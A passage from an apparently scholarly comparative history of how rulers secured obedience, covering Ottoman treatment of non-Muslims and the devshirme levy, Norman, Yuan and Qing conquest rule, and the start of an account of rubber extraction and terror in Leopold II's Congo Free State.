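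Christian peasants may have compared their position with their lives before the conquest rather than with the position of Muslims. *The Social Realities of the Ottoman Conquests in the Balkans* argues that the conquest abolished many of the labour dues that peasants had owed to lords and monasteries. A peasant freed from those dues might have thought the poll tax a fair exchange. The alternatives abroad were often worse, especially for Jews, many of whom settled in Ottoman cities after Spain expelled them in 1492. *Minorities* (2012) calls non-Muslims second-class subjects but describes the empire as more tolerant than the Christian states of its time.

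### Bishops, headmen and judges

The sultan also let non-Muslims do much of the governing of their own communities. Bishops paid the treasury for their appointments and collected dues from their flocks. Church and Jewish courts handled many disputes over marriage and inheritance, though people could take a case to the Islamic judge if they expected a better result. Headmen often divided up a tax that the community owed as a lump sum.

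The state has much less monitoring to do if it makes one man liable for the total tax. Suppose 100 households owe 10 each and one hides its money. If the others share the shortfall, each loses about 0.1, which is hardly worth a quarrel with a neighbour. If the headman has to cover it, he loses the full 10 and will look for the culprit.

Each town also had a judge, or *kadi*, whom the governor did not control. The kadi decided legal cases and supervised the tax survey, which gave the sultan a second source of information about the province.

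Judges belonged to the class of Islamic scholars, whose approval helped to make the sultan legitimate, as in Coşgel's account of the ban on printing. At first they could bargain hard. When Mehmed II, the conqueror of Constantinople, imprisoned their colleague Sinan Pasha, they threatened to burn their books and leave the country, and he released him. The historian Atçıl thinks the threat was plausible because scholars trained in Cairo or Samarkand could find work under any Muslim ruler. Mehmed tried to confine them to teaching and judging, and they gradually came to depend on Ottoman schools and posts.

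Their approval mattered mainly to Muslims, including the soldiers. The Orthodox clergy did a similar job for Christians. When Greeks rebelled in 1821, the patriarch of Istanbul excommunicated the rebels, but the government still hanged him.

### How the levy of boys worked

The harshest form of unequal treatment was the devshirme, or "collecting", a levy of boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans. An archbishop of Thessalonica was already preaching about the seizure of children in 1395. The register of a levy in 1603–04 survives, along with the decree for the area around Bursa in north-western Anatolia.

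An officer of the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, arrived in Bursa in October 1603 and registered his decree with the judge. Fathers had to present their sons aged fifteen to twenty. The regulations called for one boy from every forty households and excluded orphans, married boys and those who had learned a trade. Choosing took months. Villagers bargained, claimed exemptions or hid their sons, although hiding a boy was punishable by death.

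Scribes wrote each boy's name, parents and appearance in two registers, so that officials could trace runaways and detect substitutes. The boys travelled to Istanbul in batches of 100 to 150, wearing red clothes and hats. Their families paid for the clothes and the journey.

In the capital, officials inspected the boys and had them circumcised, and the boys became Muslims. The most promising entered the palace schools. Most of the others worked for Turkish farmers for several years and learned the language and religion from them. They then laboured in the capital until they could join the janissaries.

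They were all now the sultan's *kul*, usually translated as "slave", and he could execute them or seize their property. They also drew salaries, commanded free men and could own slaves themselves. Historians disagree about whether they were legally slaves. Islamic law protected Christian subjects who paid the poll tax, so taking their sons was hard to justify. An order of 1601 nevertheless cited a ruling by the empire's chief jurist in support of hanging any parent who resisted.

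### How many boys, and how many willing?

The register lists 2,604 boys, but nobody knows how typical that number was. Accounts of how often levies took place range from every year to every seven years. If each levy took 2,604 boys, one every seven years would have taken about 74,000 over two centuries, and one every three years about 174,000. Writers often give a total of 200,000, which would require larger or more frequent levies than these. The total can't be calculated from the rule of one boy in forty households, because officers did not always follow it. In 1603–04 they took 33 boys from Filedar, a single village in the Bursa region.

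Many families resisted. Villagers around Elbasan in Albania rebelled against the levy in 1558, and in 1564 parents from Sis, in southern Anatolia, came to Istanbul and took their sons back. A 1626 report lists 404 missing recruits. But some poor families wanted their sons chosen, and the Bursa officer had orders to turn away youths who did not qualify. In Bosnia, where special permission made Muslims eligible, 410 of the 492 boys in the 1603–04 register were Muslims.

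Georges of Michelis, a Greek from Preveza, was taken in the 1560s and rose to command the palace gardeners, who policed Istanbul. After retiring at 48, he sailed to Sicily and told the Inquisition that he wanted to clear his conscience as a man of Christian origin. As a former Muslim official, he had good reason to stress his Christianity to that court, but he had gone to it voluntarily.

### Officials with nowhere else to go

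Atçıl finds that nearly all the grand viziers, or chief ministers, in the seventy years after 1453 were either scholars or sons of Balkan and Byzantine nobles. He disputes historians' common account that Mehmed II handed the government to men from the levy after executing his grand vizier that year. One of these grand viziers, Mesih Pasha, was a nephew of the last Byzantine emperor. Such men helped to reassure newly conquered peoples, but they also had relatives and reputations outside the sultan's service. Atçıl's classification is less certain for a few grand viziers, including Zaganos Pasha, whose origins are obscure.

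From 1523 Süleyman the Magnificent gave great power to men of humble Christian birth, taken in the levy or captured in raids. He could remove them easily because without the palace they would have been peasants, and no foreign king would have valued their training. In 1555 he had his grand vizier Ahmed Pasha beheaded, even though he had promised not to dismiss him. If Ahmed had been a great lord with his own land and followers, killing him might have started a war.

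The separation from home was never complete. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, born in a Bosnian village, was grand vizier from 1565 to 1579. According to Daily Sabah (2015), he enrolled a brother and a cousin in the palace school, and his parents moved to Istanbul and converted. He also used his influence to restore the Serbian patriarchate at Peć, which helped his homeland and probably improved the sultan's standing there.

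Daily Sabah says the palace school trained 64 grand viziers. Hürriyet Daily News' *The Ottoman Empire’s No 2 man* reports that fewer than half of the 284 grand viziers were Turks. But it lists origins for only 184 of them, of whom 121, or about two-thirds, were Turks. Neither count shows how many came through the levy, since an Albanian, for example, might have been a volunteer, a captive or a noble hostage.

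The levy declined once membership of the janissaries became worth having. Soldiers wanted places for their own sons, and other Muslims used money or persuasion to get in. The corps grew from about 13,600 men in 1574 to 37,600 in 1609. By 1826 it had 135,000 men on its rolls, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, though many of them did little soldiering. Janissaries now had families, shops and neighbours, and they overthrew several sultans who threatened their interests. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

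### Was there ever a "millet system"?

Until the 1980s, most historians thought Mehmed II had divided his non-Muslim subjects into three self-governing communities, or *millets*. They believed that the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs and a chief rabbi governed their people across the empire from Istanbul for more than four centuries. Each community had a story about how Mehmed had founded its central office.

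In an influential 1982 essay, reprinted in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (2014), Braude called these stories foundation myths and argued that historians had projected nineteenth-century arrangements onto the fifteenth century. Later research supports him on the main point. Ueno (2023) explains in *Cooperation with the Empire* that the two Istanbul patriarchs were at first only two of several church authorities, with limited territory and power. The government made no comparable arrangement with Jewish leaders until the 1830s. Even in the eighteenth century, the patriarchs' charters described their people as a *taife*, an ordinary word for a group.

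In *Burying the Millet System*, Ueno (2025) finds that the government kept changing what it wanted from the clergy. It wanted money until the late seventeenth century, when it began to worry about Catholic missionaries and strengthened the Istanbul patriarchs so that they could stop their people from converting. In 1766–67 it also abolished the separate church authorities at Peć and Ohrid, which put many Serbs and Bulgarians under the patriarch of Istanbul and his mostly Greek bishops.

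In *The Ottoman Millet System*, Barkey and George Gavrilis keep the old name but describe a series of ad hoc negotiations with religious leaders. This fits Barkey's wider picture of an empire that made separate deals with each group. She sees tolerating difference as a way of ruling that suited minorities who lived scattered among other peoples. Ueno puts less weight on tolerance and more on the government's immediate needs. On either view, a uniform system of self-government cannot explain the peace of the early centuries, because it did not yet exist. Local bargains, exemptions and the sultan's army are more likely explanations.

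### Serbs and Greeks rebel

The Serbian revolt of 1804 began when one of these local bargains broke down. Village headmen near Belgrade collected taxes and dealt with the authorities for their people. Janissaries who had seized the province in defiance of the sultan killed many of these headmen. The survivors led the revolt, at first in the sultan's name, and only later demanded self-government. Levi would predict something close to this when a ruler stops keeping his side of a bargain, although here the sultan's own soldiers had broken it.

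The Greek revolt of 1821 started when a former Ottoman Greek who had served in the Russian army invaded the Danubian principalities, and it spread to southern Greece. In Istanbul, Orthodox Christians made up more than a fifth of the population and Armenians another fifth. Janissaries asked for permission to massacre both. The government refused, but it wanted to know who these people were, and its Muslim officials could not tell.

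The government therefore turned to the clergy it distrusted. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno 2025) describes how it told the Orthodox patriarch to summon the guilds and have their members vouch for one another. Mahmud found the lists useless because the carpenters, butchers and tavern keepers had not come. Christians had ten days to hand in their weapons at their patriarchates. Religious leaders later helped to run a population register and an internal passport system, partly to prove their own loyalty. Smaller groups, including Catholics and Jews, also gained officially recognised representatives. By the 1830s the empire's system was closer to the one historians had imagined for the fifteenth century.

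### Equality in 1839 and 1856

In 1839 the sultan promised security of life and property to all his subjects, whatever their religion. An edict of 1856 declared non-Muslims equal and opened government posts to them. The poll tax ended, but many non-Muslims noticed little difference because they now paid a tax to avoid military service.

Almost everyone who had been privileged lost something under equality. The official and historian Ahmed Cevdet Pasha recorded that Muslims mourned the loss of rights their ancestors had won by conquest, while some Greeks complained that the government had put them on the same level as the Jews. Greeks had ranked below Muslims but above other non-Muslims, and their clergy had gained influence from this.

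The reforms also made the communities more formal. According to *Millet System*, the reforms largely created the millet system as people now understand it, by imposing uniform administration on non-Muslim groups. *Modernizing the Millet* points out that some of the demand for this came from within the communities. In 1861, for example, Italian Jews petitioned to separate from the existing Jewish community. The government was asking people to think of themselves as equal Ottomans while dealing with many of them through their religious leaders. It had also begun to see those leaders as a danger, because foreign powers could use a dispute over their rights as a pretext to intervene.

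### The Bulgarian church of 1870

By the 1860s many Bulgarians wanted bishops who spoke their own language. In 1870 the sultan created a separate Bulgarian church, the Exarchate, and allowed further districts to join if two-thirds of their Orthodox inhabitants agreed. The patriarch of Istanbul declared the new church schismatic in 1872. The quarrel helped the sultan in the short term, because Greeks and Bulgarians competed for his support. But it also made Orthodox villagers declare which people they belonged to, and Bulgarian nationalists based the borders of the state they wanted on the church's boundaries.

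Historians are right that religious institutions both supported Ottoman rule and helped national movements form. For generations they collected money, settled disputes and gave bishops a reason to discourage revolt. They also preserved separate languages and loyalties, and trained people who could later run a national movement. But they did not make separation inevitable. Most of the Armenian leaders Ueno studied wanted to protect their community's rights inside the empire, and in Serbia village headmen mattered more than bishops.

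### Decay at home and armies from abroad

The bargain had weakened from within before the great powers ended it. From the seventeenth century the government replaced many timars with tax farms, whose holders had less reason to spare the peasants. It also lost control of its infantry. These failures help to explain why people rebelled, but not why they won. Ottoman troops crushed the first Serbian revolt in 1813, while Russia was fighting Napoleon, and an Egyptian army had retaken much of southern Greece by 1827. British, French and Russian warships then destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino. Russia's victory over the sultan in 1829 helped secure Greek independence and Serbian autonomy. A Bulgarian rising failed within weeks in 1876, but a Russian invasion the following year succeeded.

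Inequality had been cheap to maintain while Christian subjects had no strong outside protector. Once Russia was willing to fight on their behalf, the sultan had to garrison the Balkans against both his subjects and a foreign army. It is hard to know whether legal equality would eventually have lowered that cost. The Treaty of Berlin, which recognised Serbia's independence and an autonomous Bulgaria, came only 22 years after the edict of 1856, and local courts and officials continued to favour Muslims for much of that time.

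## Must foreign conquerors win acceptance? Norman England, Yuan and Qing China

A conquest dynasty is a ruling house founded by foreign conquerors who remained a small minority among their subjects. Unlike the Ottoman sultans, who could draw soldiers and judges from a large Muslim population, these conquerors arrived with little more than an army. William of Normandy founded such a dynasty in England in 1066. The Mongol ruler Kublai Khan founded the Yuan dynasty in China in 1271, and the Manchus, a people from beyond the Great Wall, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled as the Qing. No native dynasty recovered the English throne. The Yuan lost China within ninety years of completing its conquest, while the Qing held it for 267 years. If Hechter is right that good government can make alien rule legitimate, differences in how far subjects accepted their conquerors might explain why some conquests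 lasted longer than others.

The conquerors' share of the population does not explain how long they held power. Historians put the Normans and other settlers from the Continent at around 8,000 in a country of perhaps 2 million people, or 1 in 250. *Manchu Identity and the Meanings of Minority Rule*, a lecture on edX, gives the same ratio for Manchus and Chinese. The Mongols in China are harder to count, but they were probably under 2 per cent of the population. They may well have been less outnumbered than the Normans or the Manchus, yet they lost power soonest.

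### William claims to be the lawful heir

William presented himself as the rightful king. He was a cousin of Edward the Confessor, who died childless in January 1066, and he said Edward had promised him the throne. Harold Godwinson, the English earl who took it, had supposedly sworn to support William. After Harold died at Hastings, William had himself crowned in Westminster Abbey on Christmas Day. The congregation shouted its approval in English and French. According to Norman chroniclers, the guards outside took the noise for a riot and set fire to nearby houses.

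William's claim to be Edward's heir was useful even if no English person believed it. It made Harold a usurper, so William could confiscate the land of anyone who had fought for him. A Norman's right to an estate then rested on the right of the Englishman who had held it in Edward's day, which helped to settle disputes among William's own followers. Domesday Book, the survey of landholding that William ordered in 1085, follows this logic throughout and usually gives Harold only the title of earl.

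At first William left several English earls in office, but a series of revolts ended that policy. In January 1069 people in Durham killed his new earl and most of the earl's men, and that autumn a Danish fleet helped English rebels take York. William recovered the city, and over the winter his soldiers burned villages, food stores and ploughs across the north and slaughtered the livestock. The chronicler Orderic Vitalis, writing about fifty years later, put the dead at 100,000, but nobody can verify that figure.

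Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, find that the value of land in Yorkshire fell by two-thirds between 1066 and 1086. Some historians think that officials wrote "waste" where they lacked information, so the true fall may have been smaller. Even so, William gave up much of a large county's income for years to stop any rebel or Danish army from living off the land there.

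William the Conqueror had castles built across England. Most were earth mounds with a timber tower, and local people had to build them. A few dozen men could hold one against a crowd that had no siege equipment. At Lincoln, William's men destroyed 166 houses to make room for the castle.

### Who owned England in 1086

Baxter and Lewis are trying to identify every landholder in Domesday Book, which is difficult because thousands of entries give only a common first name. On their provisional count, about 1,612 landholders in 1086 were English, and together they received 8 per cent of the country's income from land. These figures overstate the English share because they count as English anyone who had lived in England under Edward, such as Osbern fitzOsbern, the Norman bishop of Exeter, who was a cousin of both Edward and William.

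Newcomers replaced nearly all the greatest English landholders. In an older count, the historian Frank Stenton found only two English laymen with estates as large as a baron's. The king and fewer than 150 lords held nine-tenths of the landed wealth, and William's share of income was almost double what Edward's had been. Baxter and Lewis point out that all the important landholders could have met in one castle hall, and suggest that William gave the most land to the men he knew best.

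Only 26 lay lords received half or more of their land from a single English predecessor. Most new estates combined pieces of dozens of old ones. Historians disagree about how much of this redistribution William planned and how much his followers seized on their own, but either way it broke up the followings that English lords could once have led into revolt.

Ordinary people lost too. The number of free peasants and other very small landholders in the survey fell by around nine-tenths, from about 34,000. Most were still alive, but the scribes no longer counted them as landholders, presumably because they now owed more to a lord. If resentment alone produced revolts, England should have had many more after 1070.

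### English courts and the price of a dead Norman

William kept the English system of local government. Sheriffs still ran the shires, free men attended the courts of the shire and of its subdivisions, the hundreds, and landholders paid the English land tax. In 1084 he charged 72 pence on each hide, the unit of assessment, three times a common earlier rate. When his officials compiled Domesday Book, they relied on local juries, half English and half Norman according to the World History Encyclopedia. The Norman lords needed their English neighbours to tell them who had owned a field twenty years earlier.

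Castles did little to protect a Norman travelling alone. Under one of William's laws, if someone killed one of the king's followers, the killer's lord had five days to hand him over. If the lord failed, he owed the king 46 marks of silver, and the whole hundred had to pay whatever he could not. Courts came to presume that any unidentified victim was Norman unless the neighbours proved that he was English. People called the fine *murdrum*, from a word for secret killing.

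The murdrum fine of forty-six marks came to 7,360 pence. A hundred (a district) assessed at 100 hides would have paid 7,200 pence in the heavy tax of 1084, so one unexplained corpse could cost it as much as that tax. Even a hundredth of the fine was painful, unlike a household's share of the tax shortfall in the Ottoman example. Villagers therefore had a strong motive to stop a killer or give him up, whatever they thought of William's right to the throne.

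Serious English revolts ended in the 1070s, and after that the main danger to the kings came from Norman barons. When many of them rebelled in 1088, William's son William II asked his English subjects for help, promised them better laws, and got the soldiers he needed. His brother Henry I married a descendant of the old English royal house in 1100 and promised to restore the laws of King Edward. As Levi would expect, the kings began to court the English when they needed something from them.

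In the late 1170s Richard fitzNigel, the royal treasurer, wrote that the English and Normans had intermarried so much that one could hardly tell them apart among free people. The Crown still kept collecting the murdrum fine, which Parliament abolished only in 1340.

### Mongol overseers and closed careers

The Mongols conquered northern China by 1234, and Kublai's armies completed the conquest of the Song dynasty in the south in 1279. Kublai gave his dynasty a Chinese name and claimed the Mandate of Heaven. According to this doctrine, heaven grants rule to a virtuous house and withdraws it from one that governs badly. Foreign conquerors could use the doctrine because it did not require Chinese birth and because victory itself could count as evidence of heaven's choice. Rebels could use it for the same reasons, whereas William's claim by descent at least disqualified anyone outside the royal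 family.

Kublai employed Chinese officials but set others to watch them. An order of 1265 gave each large district a Mongol overseer, a Chinese administrator and a Muslim deputy. Many of the Muslims came from Central Asia or Persia, and the government classed them with other western foreigners as *semu*, or "various sorts". Like the men of the Ottoman levy, they had no local following and depended on the ruler.

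Such men could still cheat Kublai. Ahmad, a Central Asian, ran his finances for about twenty years and made many enemies by pressing hard for more revenue. In 1282 Chinese conspirators lured Ahmad out at night and killed him. Kublai had the killers executed, but then learned how much Ahmad had stolen and had his body dug up.

The Mongols let most southern landowners keep their estates but closed their usual route to office. Under the Song, men had qualified by passing examinations in the Confucian classics. The Mongols held examinations in the north in 1238 and then none until 1315, two years after the emperor Ayurbarwada ordered their return. The new rules allowed up to 100 graduates every three years, with 25 places each for Mongols, *semu*, northern Chinese and southern Chinese, although the southerners were by far the largest group. Mongols and *semu* also sat an easier paper.

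Textbooks often present these groups as four formally ranked classes. Some historians doubt that this formal ranking existed, because no surviving decree creates it, and think modern scholars assembled it from separate rules on examinations, appointments and weapons. Frederick Mote accepted the categories but objected to the word "class", since a rich Chinese landowner might live far better than a poor Mongol soldier. According to edX's *ChinaX Notes Part 6*, all China's conquest dynasties applied different laws to different regions, which fits this looser picture. The dispute matters less for explaining resentment, because the rules held back ambitious southerners whether or not they formed a system.

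### Did the Yuan fall because it stayed foreign?

By the 1340s the Yuan was suffering from floods, epidemics and quarrels over the throne, and heavy printing of paper money then made matters worse. In 1351 the government conscripted about 150,000 labourers to move the Yellow River back to an old course. A religious sect with followers among the workers and in the flooded districts launched the Red Turban risings. Some rebel leaders claimed to be restoring the Song.

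The Yuan government nearly recovered. In the winter of 1354–55 its chief minister, Toghto, was close to capturing a major rebel stronghold when rivals at court had him dismissed, and his army broke up. Zhu Yuanzhang, a former Buddhist monk who had joined the rebels, took the capital in 1368 and founded the Ming dynasty.

According to edX, the Manchus later concluded that the Mongols had adapted too little to Chinese ways. Exclusion from office probably left many educated men with little reason to save the Yuan dynasty. Yet Chinese landowners raised militias against the rebels, and some scholars refused to serve the Ming out of loyalty to the Yuan. The militias may have been defending property more than Mongol rule, but neither they nor the scholars had simply been waiting to expel the foreigners. Chinese dynasties could also be short-lived. The Sui reunited China in 589 and fell in 618.

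### The Manchus arrive to avenge the Ming

The Manchus had a better opportunity to claim legitimacy than the Mongols. In April 1644 Chinese rebels took Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there hanged himself. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, then let the Manchu army through the Great Wall to help him fight the rebels. The Manchus buried the dead emperor with honour and said that they had taken the empire from the bandits who destroyed the Ming. Like William, they claimed to be punishing usurpers.

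The Manchu conquest of southern China was savage. In May 1645 Qing troops killed civilians at Yangzhou for days after the city resisted. That summer the government gave all Chinese men ten days to shave the front of the head and braid the rest of their hair, as Manchus did, or be put to death. Towns that had already surrendered rose in revolt, and Qing troops massacred the people of several, including Jiading, where the commander, Li Chengdong, was a Chinese officer who had changed sides.

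The Qing rule about hair was easy to enforce because a soldier could check a man from across the street. It also made each man show his submission in front of his neighbours, much as Syrians later had to praise Asad. But it provoked revolts that the Qing might have avoided, and it left a grievance that people could revive. Rhoads (2000), in *Manchus and Han*, describes how revolutionaries around 1903 cited newly reprinted accounts of the massacres and called for revenge.

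The Qing courted educated Chinese almost as quickly as it punished resistance. It restored the provincial examinations in 1645 and held the highest examination, in the capital, in 1646. The Yuan had not held a capital examination until 36 years after completing its conquest. The Qing also kept the Ming ministries and much of the Ming law code, and continued the sacrifices to Confucius. Landowning families could therefore hope for the same careers as before if they accepted the new dynasty.

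This bargain came with threats. In 1661 the government punished more than 13,000 degree-holders and officials in the lower Yangzi region over unpaid taxes, and many lost their degrees.

### Paired posts and walled garrisons

The conquerors belonged to the Eight Banners, hereditary military units that also included Mongols and Chinese who had joined before 1644. The dynasty reserved half of the highest government posts for bannermen, and each of the six main ministries had a Manchu and a Chinese president. The emperor could ask each president about the other. The Ottoman sultan's judges gave him a similar check, but the Manchu and Chinese presidents also had to work in the same office.

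The pairing of Manchu and Chinese officials was less equal than it looked. Bannermen, a tiny share of the population, could rise without passing the examinations that Chinese officials had to pass. Lord Macartney, who led a British embassy to China in 1793, noticed that Chinese officials stiffened and talked less freely when a Manchu joined them.

Most bannermen lived apart from the Chinese. The government cleared the Chinese out of central Beijing and turned a quarter or even half of some provincial cities into garrisons for soldiers and their families. Bannermen drew stipends and faced lighter punishments than their Chinese neighbours. This arrangement kept a loyal force close to any trouble, but it also kept the two peoples suspicious of each other. When a British force approached Zhenjiang in 1842, the garrison commander hunted for traitors among the townspeople. Elliott's *Bannerman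 and Townsman* traces how the commander's mass arrests destroyed relations between the garrison and the city it was supposed to protect.

The Qing emperors doubted that the Chinese had accepted them. Near the end of the seventeenth century, the Kangxi emperor warned an official that the Chinese did not want the Manchus to last very long. In about 1730 his son, the Yongzheng emperor, published a long defence of Manchu rule against the writings of a dead Chinese scholar. He argued from the Chinese classics that virtue mattered more than birthplace. His argument had good support in the philosopher Mencius, who had called the legendary sage king Shun an eastern barbarian by origin. Yongzheng's son withdrew the book after succeeding him.

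### The tax that stopped growing

Peasants with no hope of office had more reason to care about taxes. In 1712 Kangxi permanently fixed the number of men liable for the head tax at the previous year's count, so that a growing population would not owe more. The government later merged this tax into the land tax. China's population roughly tripled between 1700 and 1850, which would reduce each person's share of a fixed sum to about a third, before any change in prices.

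Lumen Learning, an online textbook, also describes lower taxes and the replacement of forced labour with hired workers. These measures fit Levi's argument about time horizons. The freeze was also an easy promise to monitor, because everyone could see if the emperor raised a number he had fixed for ever.

The drawback was that the government was too poor to expand. China had about 1,300 counties throughout this period, each under one magistrate. By 1850 the average magistrate was responsible for more than 300,000 people, which is close to Lloyd George's figure for British India. Magistrates paid most of their clerks and policemen from fees and surcharges, so peasants may have paid the staff much of what they saved in tax.

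### Khan to the Mongols, bodhisattva to the Tibetans

The Qing justified their rule differently outside the Chinese provinces. To the Mongols, the emperor was a great khan, and his family married into theirs. To Tibetans, he was a patron of their Buddhism and an earthly form of Manjusri, the bodhisattva of wisdom. A separate office, the Court of Dependent Peoples, dealt with these regions. Barkey's description of empire as a hub with separate bargains fits this arrangement well.

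Mongol princes who accepted the bargain supplied cavalry and helped secure a frontier from which earlier nomads had attacked China. Those who refused faced extreme violence. In the 1750s Qing armies destroyed the western Mongol nation of the Zunghars, most of whom died in the fighting, in massacres or from smallpox.

### Did the Manchus last by becoming Chinese?

The historian Ping-ti Ho argued in 1967 that the Manchus owed their success to sinicization, the adoption of Chinese culture and institutions, and he restated the argument in *In Defense of Sinicization* (Ho 1998). He says the court won the "allegiance and dedication of the Confucian elite" by promoting an orthodox form of Confucianism. His best evidence is the Taiping rebellion of 1851–64, when Chinese rebels took much of the Yangzi valley and Chinese scholar-officials raised the armies that saved the dynasty.

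Evelyn Rawski challenged this view in a 1996 address, which Rhoads quotes in his review of Huang's *Re-Orienting the Manchus*. She called the sinicization thesis a modern nationalist reading of the past and credited Qing empire-building to the dynasty's cultural links with the peoples of Inner Asia. Her later book described Qing rule as a combination of Manchu leadership styles and Chinese policies. Elliott's *The Manchu Way* argues, according to Stanford University Press's summary, that the conquerors' power depended partly on "ethnic sovereignty", which required them to stay together as a distinct group.

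Ho replied that Rawski had set up a false choice, because a person could adopt Chinese norms and remain a Manchu. His original article had already praised the Manchus for building a multi-ethnic empire. He also denied that Inner Asian styles of rule were foreign to Chinese history, since the Tang emperor Taizong had become "Heavenly Khan" to the steppe peoples in 630. *Revisiting the "Inner Asianness" of the Qing Dynasty*, a 2024 article, makes the related argument that even the court's multilingual writing centred on Confucian values.

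Much of this disagreement arises because the historians are explaining the obedience of different groups. Ho is mainly concerned with the Chinese and the educated men who governed them. The links to Inner Asia that Rawski describes help to explain why Mongols and Tibetans cooperated, and Elliott's argument concerns the bannermen who had to enforce the emperor's orders. Ho and his critics still disagree about whether the Manchus' separateness inside China strengthened the dynasty.

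Earlier conquest dynasties offer evidence for both sides. The Jurchens, ancestors of the Manchus, ruled northern China as the Jin dynasty from the twelfth century. Hong Taiji, the Manchu ruler who prepared the conquest of China, thought the Jurchens had weakened themselves by taking Chinese names and clothes. But Herbert Franke, whom Ho quotes, thinks the Jin held out so long against the Mongols partly because its officials and soldiers had come to see it as a legitimate Chinese dynasty.

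Ho's own account of the Northern Wei, an earlier foreign dynasty, shows the danger of adopting too many Chinese ways. From 494 its emperor moved the court south, banned his people's language and encouraged the nobles to marry into Chinese families. These changes made him more acceptable to his Chinese subjects, but the court grew extravagant and neglected its own soldiers in the northern garrisons, who revolted and brought the dynasty down in 534.

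The Taiping war supports Ho only in part. The rebels preached a version of Christianity and attacked Confucian teaching, so the scholar-officials were defending their own beliefs and position as well as the emperor. In 1853 the rebels killed most of the Manchu garrison at Nanjing, including families. The Manchus were still a distinct group after two centuries of separation, but they were no longer an effective army. By then the dynasty's survival depended on Chinese elites, who may have thought the Manchus were entitled to rule or merely preferred them to the Taiping.

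Still, Rhoads lists differences between Manchus and Chinese that survived until the end of the dynasty, including separate legal status, reserved posts and the refusal of Manchu women to bind their feet. Wu (2016), in *New Qing History*, summarises Elliott's view as acculturation without assimilation, meaning that Manchus adopted Chinese ways but remained a separate people. This view seems closest to the evidence.

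Historians also disagree about the sources. About a fifth of surviving Qing official documents are in Manchu, and Rawski (2012), in *Beyond National History*, warns that Chinese regimes wrote most of what survives about their dealings with other peoples. Ho doubted that the Manchu documents were as important as Rawski suggested. The dispute is also political. Wu reports that some Chinese scholars suspect that treating the Qing as an Inner Asian empire undermines China's present borders, and one denounced the approach in 2015 as neo-imperialist.

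### Why William could replace an elite and the Manchus could not

| | Norman England | Yuan China | Qing China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old elite | Lost almost all its land | Mostly kept its land but lost its usual route to office | Kept its land and shared high office |
| Institutions kept | Shires, courts and land tax | Parts of the bureaucracy, with examinations from 1315 | Ministries, law code and examinations |
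| Claim to rule | Edward's chosen heir | Mandate of Heaven | Mandate of Heaven and revenge for the Ming |
| Main use of force | Castles and devastation of the north | Conquering armies and garrisons | Massacres and segregated garrisons |
| Length of rule | No native dynasty returned | 89 years over all China | 267 years from Beijing |

William and the Manchus were outnumbered by similar margins, but the elites they faced differed greatly in size. Baxter and Lewis count 7,335 landholders in 1086, so the roughly 8,000 newcomers were enough to fill the whole class. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu guessed that half a million men in China held the lowest examination degree. If there were 150 million Chinese and one Manchu for every 250 of them, there were about 600,000 Manchus, of whom perhaps 150,000 were grown men. Most of these men did not read Chinese, and even if all of them had,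 they would have been too few to replace the educated elite.

Local government also involved different work in England and China. A Norman lord could leave an English reeve to run his manor while he fought for the king. A Chinese magistrate had to judge cases and write reports in a difficult literary language, and the Manchus needed men who could already do this. Replacing the English elite also suited William because he could pay his followers with confiscated land. The Manchus seized some land around Beijing, but they supported most bannermen with stipends that the treasury had to fund every year.

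Norman England is a strong counterexample to the claim that conquerors must win over the old elite. William destroyed that elite within twenty years, and his dynasty survived. He still needed cooperation from English jurors and reeves, and loyalty from the barons who held his castles. Qing China fits Hechter's argument better, since the dynasty offered order, careers and restrained taxation, and many Chinese worked for it willingly. But its emperors doubted that they were fully accepted, so partial acceptance, concentrated among people useful to the dynasty, may have been enough.

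Three cases are too few to separate these causes from the other differences between the conquests. The Normans and the English belonged to the same church and could marry each other, which helped Norman rule stop being foreign, whereas the Manchus discouraged marriage with Chinese outside the banners. England was also small enough for a king to ride to most revolts within weeks, and the Danes, the rebels' best hope of foreign help, accepted payment to leave. Length of rule is also a crude measure. The Mongols held northern China from 1234, 45 years before they took the south, and counting from that date makes their rule in China 50% longer.

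The Yuan and Qing cases are not independent. Before they invaded, the Manchus had the histories of the Liao, Jin and Yuan dynasties translated so that they could learn from earlier conquerors. What they read about the Mongols' mistakes may partly explain why Qing rule lasted 267 years and Yuan rule 89.

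## How long can terror pay? The Congo Free State

Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. He had told other European governments that he would end the slave trade there, and they recognised his rule on condition that the country stayed open to free trade. He made far less effort to persuade the Congolese. His state therefore comes close to the terror case in the rule of thumb for obedience, where the penalty for disobeying is very heavy and people feel almost no duty to obey.

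### How the state came to own the rubber

Holding the territory was expensive, and in 1891 and 1892 Leopold tried to make it pay. He decreed that the land and its raw materials belonged to the state. Across much of the country, only the state and the companies it chose could take rubber. The new pneumatic tyre was pushing up demand, and the northern forests had large stocks of wild rubber vines.

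The state had too few officials to collect the rubber itself, so in 1892 it gave two companies the sole right to the products of large areas. Abir, originally the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, received the Maringa and Lopori river basin for 30 years, and Anversoise received the Mongala basin for 50. Such companies also had powers normally held by governments, including the power to tax, as Lowes and Montero explain in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*.

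After Abir reorganised in 1898, the state owned half the company's shares, taxed its profits at 2 per cent and charged an export duty of half a franc per kilogram. Together these brought the state about 2.6 million francs in 1900. Harms (1975), in *The end of red rubber*, puts the state's total revenue that year at about 26 million, based on budget estimates, which were usually too low.

### How a post collected its rubber

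One or two European agents ran each company post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and set a quota, typically 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. Abir paid its agents 1,800 francs a year plus a 2 per cent commission on the rubber, and cut the pay of those who missed their targets. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga earned 16,800 francs in commission, more than nine times his basic salary.

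Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with modern rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. The companies recruited most of them from other parts of the Congo, because strangers were more willing to use violence. If a man fell short of his rubber quota, sentries might whip him, kill him or hold his family hostage. Taking hostages left him free to keep collecting.

The companies also had to watch the sentries. To stop them wasting ammunition, agents demanded a severed human hand for every bullet used. A sentry who had missed, or had shot an animal for food, therefore had a reason to cut the hand off a living person.

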